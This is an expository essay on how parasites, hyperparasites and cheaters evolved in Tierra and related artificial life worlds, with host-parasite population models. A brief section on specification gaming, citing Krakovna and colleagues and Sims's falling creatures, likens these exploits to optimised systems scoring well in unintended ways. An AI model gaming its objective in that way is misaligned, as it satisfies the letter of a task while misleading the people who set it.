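# Parasites and Rule Exploitation in Artificial Life Worlds Without a Scored Objective

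## What does it mean for an artificial world to have no objective?

Artificial life researchers build lifelike processes, most often in software, to study evolution and behaviour outside biology. One classic experiment fills a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Nobody scores the programs, but memory and processor time are scarce, so some leave many descendants while others die out. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described the best known of these worlds, Tierra (Spanish for Earth). Some programs there soon lost the ability to copy themselves and relied on their neighbours' copying code. Other programs later appeared that took advantage of these parasites.

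Digital parasites will seem familiar to AI researchers, whose systems often score highly in ways nobody wanted. But a parasite's world assigns no scores, so whether anything has gone wrong when the parasite spreads depends on what the world's designer supplied.

### Two ways to select a program

Tierra is an example of digital evolution, in which replication, variation and selection happen inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes two common methods of selection. In the first, which resembles horse breeding, the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores every individual, and the software breeds from those with the best scores. A walking robot's score could be the distance it covers before it falls. The second method has no target and no formula.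 Programs compete for processor cycles to run their copying code and for storage to hold the copies; those that manage to reproduce persist, and the rest disappear. Engineers mostly use fitness functions because they want a particular result. Researchers use open competition mainly to study evolution itself.

The two methods also differ in how individuals are copied. Under a fitness function, an individual is usually an inert piece of data, which the surrounding software copies if its score is high enough. In Tierra, each program contains its own copying routine. Ray argued that if individuals do not replicate themselves, the simulator has to fix the selection criteria beforehand, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He expected freely evolving creatures to discover ways of exploiting one another, and with them "implicit fitness functions that we would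 never think of". He did not test his opinion about creativity, and Lehman and colleagues report many inventive results from runs with ordinary fitness functions.

Implicit fitness is an organism's success at leaving copies. It depends on the rules of the world and the other organisms in it, so it can change even when the organism does not. A parasite's implicit fitness is zero when it is alone in memory, but may exceed its host's when hosts surround it.

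A digital organism is a program that lives in an artificial world, where it is copied, mutates, and competes for resources. Its genome is its list of instructions. Ray's first organism had 80 instructions, which both carried out the copying and were passed to the offspring. The organisms run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that executes their instructions and enforces the world's rules. Ray had several reasons for not running them directly on a real computer. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate, whereas on a virtual machine they are only data. A world tied to one model of computer would also become obsolete with it. Finally, almost any random change to ordinary machine code leaves a program that does not work. The virtual machine acts as the organisms' physics, so they can do anything it permits, including things the designer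 did not think of.

A mutation is a random change to the genome. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* lists the usual kinds: replacing one instruction with another, inserting an extra one, or deleting one. Some mutations make no difference, and most of the others slow or stop the organism's copying. Selection spreads the few that speed it up.

A parasite is an organism that cannot replicate alone and uses another organism's code or resources to reproduce. A hyperparasite exploits a parasite's attempt to replicate, so that the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyperparasite. Parasitism is often also a rule exploit, meaning a behaviour that succeeds through a feature or flaw of the world whose effect the designer did not foresee. The two ideas are distinct, though, because a designer may foresee parasites and an exploit may have no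 victim.

### From Core War to program soups

These worlds descend from Core War, a 1984 game in which two programs take turns executing instructions in one shared memory, each trying to make the other crash. People write the programs, and Ray doubted that such code would ever evolve. Its language seems to have only ten operations, but when he counted the numbers built into each instruction, he arrived at about 100 billion variants, compared with 64 codons in the genetic code. By then, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Core-Evolution*, had turned the game into an evolving world by making the copy instruction err at random and rationing computation at each memory address. In their simulator, the first in a line of work called Coreworld, programs written by people died out, while loops and dense clusters of instructions formed and persisted. In 1990 Ray developed Tierra, with a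 language of 32 instructions that he designed to tolerate mutation. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology; as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* recounts, they let organisms earn extra processor cycles by performing calculations the researcher chose. Tierra and Avida both start from an ancestor, a self-copying program written by a person, but the program soups of the 2020s do not. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, then repeatedly joined strings in pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the result in two. In 40 per cent of the runs, stable self-replicators arose within 16,000 rounds without a fitness function.

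Agüera y Arcas and colleagues credited most of these replicators to the programs' rewriting of themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team named after the soup's minimal programming language, weakens that account. It uses a detector that can spot a single replicator before it spreads to count how many programs each method goes through, on average, to produce one. The soup needed about 5 million. Random strings with all byte values equally likely took 29 million, but strings drawn from a mixture rich in valid instructions took 450,000, and adding one more helpful value to the mixture reduced that to 94,000. So interaction has no special power to produce replicators in this setting, but it does let them spread, since a replicator can take over the soup only by overwriting other programs. Selection in such a world starts with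 the first program that copies itself reliably, without the experimenter having to introduce it.

### Rules, score and expectation

The designer of an artificial world can supply rules, a score and an expectation. Rules determine what is possible, including which instructions exist, who may write to which stretch of memory, how the machine shares out processor time, and when an organism dies. A score, or scored objective, is a number computed by the experimenter's code that determines which individuals the system keeps or copies. An expectation is whatever the designer hopes or assumes will happen, and the virtual machine has no access to it. An objective-free world has rules and an expectation but no score.

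Ray wanted diversity and complexity to grow as they did in the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to 600 million years ago. He would call a system living only if it evolved structures that its creator had not "preconceived". Since surprise was part of what he hoped for, it is hard to count any particular surprise as a failure. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. Two designers could therefore watch the same parasite spread in the same world and disagree about whether anything odd had happened.

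The line between rules and score is less clear than the definitions suggest, because rules can push selection in a direction the designer picks. In Tierra, each organism's turn on the processor lasts for a number of instructions proportional to its genome length raised to a power that Ray could set. Size makes no difference at a power of 1, while higher powers favour long organisms and lower powers favour short ones. This biases selection, but the organisms still do their own copying. Tierra's handling of death is closer to a score. Organisms wait in a queue for deletion, and those whose instructions cause errors move towards the front, so the number of errors affects which organisms survive. But that count penalises malfunction and has little to do with the diversity Ray wanted. Tierra probably fits the objective-free label about as well as a working system can.

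Avida is harder to classify. The experimenter chooses logical operations to reward, and an organism that performs one of them receives more processor time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore describe Avida as adding "a concept of fitness" to a design that otherwise resembles Tierra. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* describes replication rates in Avida as "not user-defined" and as the result of what the genomes do in their environment. Both descriptions are accurate. Avida has no objective when the rewards are switched off, and switching them on adds a score that speeds up replication but does not replace it.

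A score and implicit fitness can favour different programs in the same world. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a test to a soup of random 32-byte programs. Each program had to evaluate a polynomial on three sample inputs, and success raised its chance of interacting with another program from 0.3 to 1, less a deduction in some runs for slow calculation. The experimenters' software never copied programs, so one that solved its polynomial but could not replicate was eventually replaced by one that could. The first replicators to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, even though the test was still in force. The number recovered when a replicator that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over. Implicit fitness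 also favoured this compact type because it withstands mutation better, and it still took over without the test, but more slowly.

### Specification gaming

AI researchers usually call an unwanted kind of success "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind.

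In a well-known case from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Lehman and colleagues describe his first attempt to evolve movement on land, in a simulation with gravity and friction. Each creature was scored on its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, converting their height into speed. Some added a somersault to get further. He fixed this by giving each creature time at the start to use up the energy of its initial stance and rewarding only the motion that came after.

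The rules of Sims's world worked correctly, since tall things do fall. But Sims scored average ground speed when he wanted active locomotion, so creatures could score well by falling over instead. He could fix this by changing what he measured.

A Tierran parasite does not fit this description. It leaves many copies of itself, but nothing in Tierra's code sets the number of copies as a target, so the parasite has no literal specification to satisfy. It is also not clear that the intended outcome failed to occur. Ray wanted ecological variety, and he reported parasitism as one of the interactions that had emerged spontaneously from a single ancestor. In their collection, Lehman and colleagues put Sims's creatures under misspecified fitness functions and Ray's parasites under convergence with biology.

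The two cases are still alike, because each spread by taking less work than doing the whole job. A falling body needs no gait, and a parasite needs no copying routine of its own, so it has a shorter genome to copy. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. If Tierra's rules count as a specification in that sense, one can still ask whether the parasites gamed them.

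## How did parasites appear in Tierra?

Whether Tierra's parasites exploited its rules depends on what the rules allowed. Ray wrote those rules into the machine language and operating system of Tierra's virtual machine, then placed a single self-copying program in its memory. The parasites, and the programs that later lived off them, descended from that program through random errors. Ray published the original program's full listing, so readers can trace how one small error produced a parasite.

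### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

Tierra's organisms live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a stretch of it and has its own virtual processor. The processor's instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction to execute and normally moves through memory one step at a time. Four registers hold the addresses and numbers the program is working with, and a small stack stores values it will need again. The processor keeps the same registers and stack wherever its pointer goes, and nearly all of Tierra's parasitism depends on this.

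In Core War, programs could destroy each other by writing over each other's code. Ray wanted something like a cell membrane to prevent this, so a Tierran organism can write to only two blocks of memory: the one it was born in and one it can request for its offspring. When it divides, it loses the right to write to the second block, which becomes an independent organism with its own processor. The parent can then request another block. Ray called the membrane "semi-permeable" because it blocks writing but lets any organism read its neighbour's code and run it on its own processor.

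The operating system gives each organism a short turn on the processor through a circular queue called the slicer. A newborn joins just ahead of its mother, so it waits a full round for its first turn. When all turns are the same length, short organisms have the advantage because they copy themselves in fewer turns.

Copying would soon fill the soup, so a procedure called the reaper starts killing organisms once memory is 80 per cent full. It takes them from the top of the deletion queue, and newborns enter at the bottom. An organism moves up one place each time it makes an error, unless the one ahead has made more errors. It moves down when it succeeds at either of two instructions that often fail. Even a program that works well is more likely to die as it ages. Death frees an organism's memory and removes it from both queues, but its code stays in the soup until another organism writes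 over it.

### Addresses made of patterns

In most machine languages, a jump instruction contains the numerical address of its destination. Ray kept numbers out of Tierra's instructions so that the language would stay small. A program that needs the number 4 must build it by setting the lowest bit of an empty register to 1 and shifting it left twice.

Thomas Ray borrowed Tierra's addressing method from molecular biology. Two proteins drift about until their complementary surfaces meet, so neither needs the other's coordinates. Tierra imitates this with two instructions that do nothing when executed, nop_0 and nop_1, or 0 and 1 for short. A row of them forms a template. If a jump is followed by 0001, the machine searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, the same pattern with every digit flipped. The instruction pointer moves to the end of that pattern and continues from there.

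Ray generally limited the search to a distance of 200 to 400 instructions. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) gives the usual limit as five times the average genome size, or 400 instructions for organisms as long as the ancestor. If there is no match within that distance, the machine ignores the jump and records an error, which moves the organism closer to death.

The search can cross the boundaries between organisms. An intact organism normally finds the matching template in its own genome, because that match is the nearest. An organism that has lost the template can find it in a neighbour.

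### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* lists its 80 instructions. Of these, 48 are 0s and 1s that form twelve templates of four, and three are spacers that separate neighbouring templates. The remaining 29 carry out the self-copying.

The ancestor uses instructions 0 to 22 to measure itself. Its genome begins with the template 1111 and ends with the template 1110 and a spacer. It searches backwards for its beginning with the template 0000, and forwards for its end with 0001. It then subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80, and keeps its starting address and length in its registers.

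The reproduction loop comes next and runs to instruction 38. It requests a block of 80 instructions for the offspring, then calls the copy procedure, which it finds by searching for the template 1100. When the copying is complete, the ancestor divides and jumps back to request another block.

The copy procedure occupies instructions 40 to 74. It saves the registers on the stack, then copies instructions from parent to offspring one at a time. After each copy, it reduces the count of remaining instructions by one and moves both addresses forward by one. When the count reaches zero, it restores the registers and returns the instruction pointer to where the procedure was called.

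The ancestor executes 839 instructions in its first replication and 813 in each one after that. The listing accounts for all of them. Each full pass through the copy loop takes ten instructions, including four 0s and 1s that the pointer runs over. Copying the genome takes 794 instructions, made up of 79 full passes and a final one of four instructions, and everything else takes 19. The first replication takes 26 more because the organism has to measure itself, and its registers keep the result for later replications.

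Copying takes about 98 per cent of the work of reproduction, and each instruction missing from a genome saves the organism from executing ten. The copy procedure is the longest part of the ancestor, so it takes the most work to copy.

### One flipped bit

Ray's runs began with one ancestor. After about 400,000 instructions, its descendants numbered about 375 and filled the soup to the reaper's threshold. Meanwhile the simulator introduced errors by flipping a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed and once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also made the processors slightly unreliable, so an instruction meant to add one occasionally added two or nothing.

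A flipped bit changes an instruction. It cannot itself lengthen or shorten a genome, but it can change the length an organism finds when it measures itself. Ray's example is instruction 42, the third digit of the template 1100, which marks the start of the copy procedure. Flipping the instruction's lowest bit changes the template to 1110, the marker for the end of the genome.

An organism born with this error searches forwards for its end marker and finds the false one first. It calculates its length as 45, requests a block of that size, and copies only instructions 0 to 44. Because it no longer has a 1100 template, its call for a copy procedure has to find one in a neighbour. The mutant therefore already depends on other organisms, although it still carries nearly all the copying code.

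Its offspring does not carry that code. Ray named each genotype by its length and three letters for its order of appearance at that length, so the ancestor is 0080aaa and this offspring is 0045aaa. 0045aaa has the instructions for measuring itself and the reproduction loop, but no copy procedure. The false end marker is now in the right place, close to the end of the genome, so 0045aaa measures itself correctly and its descendants are also 45 instructions long.

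The parasite 0045aaa cannot reproduce alone in the soup because its call finds no match. If an ancestor is within the search limit, the call moves the parasite's pointer to the ancestor's copy procedure. The parasite's registers still hold its own address and length, so the ancestor's code copies the parasite. The procedure then returns the pointer to where the parasite made the call, and the parasite divides.

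Write protection cannot stop a parasite from running its host's code, since the parasite writes nothing in the host's memory. The host loses no processor time, because its own processor can run the same code at the same time. Ray described these parasites as harmless to their hosts except as competitors.

Parasites are strong competitors, however. A parasite executes 444 instructions in the copy loop to copy its 45 instructions. If its other work still takes 19, it executes 463 in total, compared with the ancestor's 813. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, a page of his online account of Tierra, says parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts.

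Ray found that parasites typically began to emerge within the first few million instructions of a run, which is about what one would expect from his error rates. With 375 organisms in the soup, the critical bit in instruction 42 should flip in one of them roughly once every three to five million instructions. The Toshiba laptop he used for much of the development work executed more than 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so the wait would have been well under an hour.

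Ray's collection of saved genotypes also suggests that 0045aaa was not a rare accident. It contained 191 genotypes of length 45, more than any other length below 78, although many could have been variants of one successful family.

### Why parasites do not take over

Parasites copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts, so they might be expected to replace them. Ray tested this by putting the two together with mutation switched off, so that neither could evolve. He also had to require offspring to be identical to their parents, because parasites tend to scramble genomes even without mutation. Conditions in the soup favoured small organisms.

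The parasites spread at first, and the hosts declined. But as hosts became scarce, most parasites no longer had a copy procedure within the search limit, so they could not reproduce. Each failed call also counted as an error, which moved them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites died off, the hosts recovered and the cycle started again.

Ray compared this with the cycles that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had derived in the 1920s for interacting populations such as predators and prey. If H is the number of hosts and P the number of parasites, the simplest form of their equations is:

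dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − mP

Hosts multiply at rate a, and parasites die at rate m. The term cHP is the growth of the parasite population, which depends on encounters with hosts and shrinks towards zero when hosts are rare. The term bHP is the loss that parasites cause to hosts. In Tierra, this loss occurs because parasites occupy memory that hosts' offspring could have used. Ray gave no values for these rates, so his claim is about the pattern of rising and falling numbers, not a precise fit.

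A self-replicator can eliminate its competitors because it doesn't need them, whereas a parasite that eliminated its hosts would also eliminate the code that copies it. Ray also ran soups that began with one self-replicating organism of length 79 and one longer self-replicator. The 79 coexisted with rivals of length 80 and 81, but a rival of length 93 was extinct after about 6 million instructions. One of length 89, which needed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to replicate, lasted less than a million.

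### Resistant hosts and the parasite that got past them

When Ray let the soup evolve with mutation switched on, some hosts became resistant to parasites. Organisms of length 79 sometimes dominated the soup for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. He tested one of these hosts, 0079aab, by starting a soup with a single 0045aaa parasite between two of them. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. When he repeated the experiment with ancestors as the hosts, parasite and host settled into a stable cycle. The resistance therefore came from the host's genotype. Greater speed can hardly explain it, since 0079aab is only one instruction shorter than the ancestor, which saves little more than 1 per cent of the work.

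The 1991 paper does not explain how the resistance worked, but Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reports that parasites could get round it by measuring themselves again before each replication. Running the resistant host's code may therefore have spoiled the parasite's record of its own address and length. The parasite 0045aaa measures itself only once, so it could not recover from such a loss. This explanation is an inference from the remedy, but it fits the rest of the sequence, in which a parasite's registers are again the weak point.

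The successful parasite was 0051aao, a direct descendant of 0045aaa with seven new instructions in place of instruction 39. When Ray tested it against 0079aab, the two entered a stable cycle, much as 0045aaa had done with the ancestor. He also tested the fourteen earlier genotypes of the same length, 0051aaa to 0051aan, and none could invade, so the particular sequence mattered, not just the length. In the ancestor, instruction 39 is the spacer after the jump that starts the next replication, a plausible place for a change that makes the parasite measure itself again.

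Ray did not know where the seven instructions had come from. Bit flips cannot insert code, but he found that parasites copied so inaccurately that they transferred pieces of genome between organisms, and that this could keep evolution going even without mutation. He had not worked out the mechanism, but thought the parasites probably could not distinguish live code from dead code or half-finished offspring. The soup contains all three, since the reaper does not erase the organisms it kills.

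According to the 1994 paper, hosts evolved resistance to parasites in only some runs, and parasites overcame it in some of the runs that resistant hosts had come to dominate.

### Capturing the parasite's processor

Some hosts did more than resist parasites; they exploited them. The hyperparasite 0080gai is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. It can replicate on its own, and parasites can find and call its copy procedure. Two of its changes let it benefit from such a call.

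The first difference is at the end of the copy procedure, where the ancestor returns the pointer to the caller but the hyperparasite sends it to its own reproduction loop. A parasite that calls the hyperparasite's copy procedure therefore never gets its pointer back.

The second is that the hyperparasite measures itself after every replication, while the ancestor does so only once. The measuring code writes the hyperparasite's address and length into the registers of whichever processor runs it. When the parasite's processor runs this code, it loses the parasite's address and length and copies the hyperparasite from then on.

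The parasite does get one copy of itself. During the first call, its registers still hold its own details, so the hyperparasite's code copies the parasite and completes the division. The code replaces those details only after that.

Neither change would be enough alone. If the procedure failed to return but the registers kept their values, the captured processor would presumably go on copying the parasite. If the hyperparasite measured itself again but its copy procedure returned normally, the parasite's instruction pointer would leave before reaching the measuring code. Repeating the measurement also takes little computation, since in the ancestor it would add 26 instructions to a replication of more than 800.

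In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray described a hyperparasite as a program that makes itself parallel by recruiting a stolen processor. With two processors running its code, it can produce two offspring at once. Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, another page of the online account, explains that a parasite makes this theft possible by running another organism's code, which exposes it to whatever that code does. The hyperparasite takes processor time from the parasite, whereas a parasite uses its host's information without depriving the host of it.

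Ordinary hosts leave a parasite's processor unharmed, so the parasite population can recover when hosts become common again. Hyperparasites prevent another cycle because they make each parasite that calls them copy hyperparasites, and they can still replicate without any parasites. Ray found that they drove the parasites to extinction and took over the soup.

### Organisms that need a neighbour, and the cheater

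After the parasites had gone, most organisms left in the soup were closely related hyperparasites, and the pressure to become shorter continued. Ray found that a new form of length 61 soon dominated. He called it social because it could replicate only in groups.

His example is 0061acg. Like other hyperparasites, it returns to its measuring code after each replication, but the jump back searches for a template at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism lies immediately before it in memory, the pointer lands on the template in that neighbour's tail. It then runs off the end of the neighbour, without executing anything important, into the start of 0061acg, where the measuring code is. Without such a neighbour, the replication fails.

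Ray attributed the loss of independent copying to the shorter genome it allowed. The social organisms are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight patterns, too few to give each of the ancestor's twelve templates its own. Using a neighbour's tail as a landing place eases this shortage because one template can then serve two purposes. The disadvantage of relying on neighbours is small as long as nearly all of them are close relatives with the same tail.

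The arrangement also leaves a gap between two organisms that every replication has to cross, and the 27-instruction cheater 0027aab exploits it. The cheater sits between two social organisms, so a pointer that runs off the end of the first enters the cheater before it reaches the second. The cheater's code puts its own address and length into the registers, then passes the pointer to the social organism just after the measuring code. The social organism then uses its own copy procedure and processor time to copy the cheater.

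Hyperparasites had eliminated the parasites by overwriting the registers of any processor that ran their measuring code. Cheaters, which are a third of the ancestor's length, do the same to the hyperparasites' descendants, but only in the moment when the instruction pointer passes through them. Ray called cheaters hyper-hyper-parasites, though like the first parasites, they rely on another organism's code to do the copying.

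The sequence from the first parasite to the cheater took about a billion instructions, which would have taken three or four days of continuous running on Ray's laptop. He made his long runs on larger machines that executed about a million instructions a minute. At that speed, the sequence would take about 17 hours.

Ray did not report how many runs went through every stage. He tested resistance and its circumvention in controlled experiments that placed particular genotypes together. For the later forms, he relied mainly on reading their code, which shows how each one works but not how often such forms evolve.

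### What Ray designed

Ray designed the language, the operating system and the ancestor. He also let organisms run one another's code and let the search for a template continue across the boundaries between them. A program with no copy procedure needed both to reproduce. Nothing in the simulator rewarded parasitism or defence against it, and Ray wrote neither into the ancestor. The first parasite was just over half of the ancestor's genome, cut short because one flipped bit had created a marker in the wrong place.

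It is less clear how much Ray foresaw. He wrote in his 1991 paper that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between organisms are possible, including those between parasite and host, and that programs would evolve to exploit the system's features. But he published this after the first runs, so it is weak evidence of what he had expected. He told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". He may have expected exploitation in general without anticipating its particular forms. If so, parasitism in Tierra is a rule exploit that uses a deliberate feature, and the surprise was how organisms used it.

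Open access to code can also benefit both organisms. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, of 46 and 64 instructions. Both kept the measuring code, but only the longer one had the copy procedure. Neither could replicate alone, but in the same soup each used the other's copy of the code it lacked, and both populations persisted. Ray did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved without his help.

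## Why do parasites appear wherever programs copy programs?

Tierra's first parasite could reproduce because its neighbours' code would copy any block of memory that the registers described, even one that could not copy anything itself. Ray designed the copying to work this way, but biology suggests that parasites are not peculiar to his design. Viruses rely on the machinery of the cells they infect, and DNA sequences called transposons spread within genomes in a similar way. In most environments virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 times, and sequences from such parasites account for at least half of vertebrate DNA. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) collected these figures in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* and concluded that no population of replicators could stay free of parasites for long.

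### The case for inevitability

Koonin and colleagues consider a replicator that encodes a replicase, the machine that does the copying, and carries a recognition signal that marks what the replicase should copy. In known organisms and viruses, the signal is much shorter than a gene. An error that deletes part of the replicase code but leaves the signal intact produces a shorter replicator that existing replicases still copy. This replicator takes less time and material to copy and makes no replicase of its own, so it is a parasite.

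The argument needs several assumptions. Copying must be accurate enough for offspring to resemble their parents but must sometimes go wrong. Differences between replicators must affect how many copies they leave, and resources must be scarce enough to make them compete. Short replicators must copy faster than long ones, and the replicase must recognise replicators that lack some of its code. All of this holds in Tierra. It also held in test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, in which RNA shrank until little more than the recognition signal remained. Viroids, small RNAs that cause disease in plants, are a natural example. They encode no proteins and depend entirely on the host's copying machinery.

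A replicator could protect itself by making the recognition signal identical to the whole replicase code, because any deletion would then stop the copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that such a replicator would not last. While there are no parasites, a complete check is a burden with no benefit, so replicators with a less burdensome, partial check outcompete it. Mutation also tends to remove full protection, because only one arrangement provides it, while a great many unprotected ones work about as well. Yitzhak Pilpel, a referee of the paper, suggested that a replicator might gain protection without an added burden by placing the signal inside the replicase gene. Koonin and colleagues replied that overlap is not enough, because a deletion elsewhere in the gene would still leave the signal working.

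Evidence from microbes supports the claim that defence is a burden. Microbes lose defence genes more often than genes with other functions, and on average these genes lower their carriers' fitness. Koonin and colleagues also give a physical reason for the burden. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so any system that compares a candidate with a stored description must use energy. Another referee, Eric van Nimwegen, accepted the evolutionary argument but called the physical one a misunderstanding. Replicators use up energy all the time, he wrote, and there is no reason to think that evolution minimises this. He also objected that the model did not cover every conceivable replicator. Koonin and colleagues agreed and said that they were not claiming a mathematical proof, but they kept the physical argument.

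The dispute about the physics matters little for digital worlds. A program that checks its partner uses processor time, and the virtual machine determines how much. The argument requires only that checking takes some processor time and doesn't benefit the replicator while parasites are absent. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) similarly bases the case on two points, that random change easily turns a replicator into a parasite and that highly efficient immunity takes a lot of resources.

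### When everyone shares the copier

Two small models illustrate how parasites affect their hosts. Their numbers are arbitrary and describe no real system. Let x be the share of space that replicators occupy, y the share that parasites occupy, and F = 1 − x − y the free space. In the first model a replicator cannot copy itself, but copies any other individual it meets:

dx/dt = k x² F − d x

dy/dt = m x y F − d y

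The term x² appears because two replicators have to meet, one to copy and one to be copied. A parasite also has to meet a replicator to be copied, which gives the term xy. Every copy needs free space, and individuals of both kinds die at rate d.

With k = 10, d = 1 and no parasites, births balance deaths when 10x(1 − x) = 1, which gives x = 0.89 or x = 0.11. A population that starts above 0.11 settles at 0.89. Below 0.11, replicators meet too rarely to replace their losses, and the population dies out despite having plenty of space.

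Suppose a few parasites that copy faster, with m = 15, enter the population when x = 0.89. The product xF is then 0.1, so replicators only just replace themselves (10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0), while parasites grow at a rate of 15 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.5. The parasites' growth rate exceeds the replicators' by (m − k)xF, which is positive as long as there are any replicators and any free space, so the ratio y/x keeps rising.

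Both populations must then die out. If the ratio rises without limit, x must shrink towards zero because y cannot exceed 1, and the parasites die out once nothing is left to copy them. The ratio can level off only if copying has almost stopped, and then everyone dies. Unlike in Tierra, a shortage of hosts does not help the hosts recover, because replicators need one another as much as parasites need them. Once x falls below 0.11, even removing every parasite would no longer save the population.

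Koonin and colleagues' own equations have the same form. They write R for replicators, P for parasites and K for the capacity of the environment. A parasite copies q times faster than a replicator and uses q times fewer resources. The replicators have a defence of strength e, which slows parasites by a factor of 1 + e and the replicators themselves by a factor of 1 + αe, where α measures its cost. With u and v for the two death rates, the equations are:

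dR/dt = R² (1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + αe) − u R

dP/dt = q R P (1 − (R + P/q)/K) / (1 + e) − v P

If the death rates are equal, the defence keeps parasites out only when the ratio (1 + e)/(1 + αe) is greater than q. When α = 0.1, keeping out a parasite that copies twice as fast requires e to exceed 1.25. The ratio can never exceed 1/α, so at this α no defence can keep out a parasite that copies ten times as fast. Without a defence, the ratio is 1, so any faster parasite can invade.

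These equations support only part of the 2017 paper's title. In *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), including all three 2017 authors, worked out every possible long-run outcome. Except at one exact balance of the parameters, either the whole system collapses or the replicators eliminate the parasites. Making the parasites more harmful produced only unstable forms of coexistence. The model therefore explains why parasites appear and why a population without them is vulnerable, but it does not explain how they persist.

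In the model by Berezovskaya and colleagues, host and parasite can coexist if the parasite draws its resources from the host, as a small virus does. Free space then no longer limits the parasite's growth, so that term drops out of its equation. Under some conditions the two reach a steady balance, and under others their numbers rise and fall indefinitely. The researchers concluded that a parasite that begins as a damaged copy of its host must become substantially different from it before the two can coexist stably.

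### When the host copies itself

Hosts and parasites can also differ because the host needs no partner, which is how Tierra's organisms work. The second illustrative model has hosts that copy themselves:

dx/dt = a x F − d x

dy/dt = b x y F − d y

Let a = 2, b = 5 and d = 0.2. Without parasites, hosts fill 0.9 of the space. Parasites can invade because they initially grow at a rate of 5 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.25. Hosts multiply whenever free space F exceeds d/a = 0.1, however rare they are, so F settles at 0.1. Parasites then hold steady only when the hosts' share x is a/b = 0.4, and they fill the remaining 0.5.

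This balance is stable. Hosts refill the space that dying parasites leave, as they did in Ray's soup. A disturbance fades smoothly with these numbers, but with a higher death rate and a more efficient parasite (d = 0.6 and b = 50), the populations oscillate before they settle. Ray's populations also cycled, but his soup held only a few hundred organisms and limited how far a parasite could search for its host. The model includes neither feature, so it explains why his hosts and parasites could coexist but does not reproduce his cycles.

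Parasites do not always succeed, even in this model. If b is less than about 2.2, they cannot replace their losses when hosts are most common. The model in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) has a similar limit. Its parasites must collect a certain amount of reward before they can replicate, and when that amount is very large, uninfected hosts multiply faster than the infection spreads and the parasites quickly decline. A parasite that relies on its host's copier must take much less work to copy than the host, or the saving will not make up for its dependence.

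### What space changes

The shared-copier model assumes that any individual can meet any other. If each one instead occupies a place on a surface and can interact only with its neighbours, the same equations roughly describe each small patch, with x, y and F as local values. Parasites still outcompete and destroy the replicators around them, then die out. But replicators from uninfected patches can spread into the empty ground, so the ratio of parasites to replicators can rise in every infected patch without rising across the whole surface.

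Enclosing genes in cells can have an even stronger effect. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulated genes inside simple dividing cells. At the start, a quarter of the gene copies in each cell were parasites, which replicated 50 per cent faster than useful genes. The parasites had practically disappeared after about 16 generations, and the researchers found no setting in which they coexisted with the useful genes. Cells that by chance inherit fewer parasites grow and divide sooner, so selection among cells outweighs the parasites' advantage inside them. This result is evidence against the claim that parasites always persist. It is weaker evidence about whether they always arise, because the researchers introduced these parasites themselves.

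Compartments do not always protect replicators from parasites, however. *Chasing the Origin of Viruses* describes a model in which replicators sealed inside compartments died out once parasites appeared, unless genes sometimes moved between compartments. This movement let replicators reach new compartments before parasites arose there. The modellers chose settings that produced both outcomes, so the model shows that such a rescue is possible but not how common it would be. For real microbes, Berezovskaya and colleagues cite models which suggest that microbes must exchange genes to avoid a fatal build-up of harmful mutations, but that exchange at the necessary rate also stops them from eliminating parasites.

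### Stringmol, where programs copy one another

The artificial world Stringmol closely resembles the shared-copier model, but its replicators are working programs that can evolve new ways to copy. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used it to study what happens after parasites appear. Stringmol's organisms are strings of instructions. Two strings stick together with a probability that depends on how well parts of their sequences match, and one of them then runs its program, which normally copies the other. There are no scores, and uncopied strings eventually decay.

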